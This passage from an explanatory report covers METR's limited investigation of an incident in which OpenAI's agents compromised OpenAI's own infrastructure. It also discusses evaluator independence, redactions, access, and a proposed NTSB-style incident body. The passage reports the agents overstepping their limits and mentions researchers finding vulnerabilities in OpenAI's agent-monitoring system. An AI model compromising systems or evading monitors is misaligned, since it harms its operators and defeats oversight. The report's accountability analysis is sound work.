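OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. The period it chose ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and also closed to its own researchers. They had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes.

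Measured against METR's July plan, the biggest gap is that the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. It also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern. Painter could tell the Senate in detail what the agents did, but he couldn't tell from this work whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

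Hawley had already opened his own inquiry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its account. Axios also accurately described the outside investigation as incomplete and limited in scope, and METR's investigators listed most of the limits themselves.

### Money, access and independence

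METR depends on AI companies for access to their models. Its policy is to take no payment from companies for independent assessments, but it often accepts free use of their models, which was worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. In August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. The free use was worth less than 1% of that, so METR could presumably have paid for it.

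The investigators also needed things from OpenAI that money would not have bought. OpenAI let them run its model ten times faster by the end than at the start. It also switched off filters that had been blocking their cybersecurity work, a change the investigators called crucial.

Access is therefore a more serious problem than funding. METR's investigators acknowledged that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this concern influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR could state whether anything important had been removed. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important apart from the redactions marked in the text.

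Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily in the autumn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR's rules usefully allow it to tell readers that evidence is missing, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

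Some people don't think METR has earned that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with ties like that would probably have to withdraw from an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some outside evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

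Anthropic nevertheless began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. METR's ban on payment addresses the worry about money fairly well, but not Gyges's points about friendships and about access that a company can withdraw.

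METR has still published findings that must have been unwelcome to companies. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Companies also have some reason to be careful about whom they give access to. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

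Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want to take the decision about access away from the companies. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they called for a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents and compel companies to hand over documents and testify. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can require airlines to preserve wreckage and records. The body would investigate only after a clearly defined trigger and would limit its investigation to the incident. The law could protect some confidential information, which might ease companies' fears about what they disclose.

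Arnold and Llerena want the new body to be able to work with outside experts like METR. The body could then demand evidence that METR currently has to ask for. It would also need people who understand these models well, and many of them probably have friends at the companies they would be investigating.
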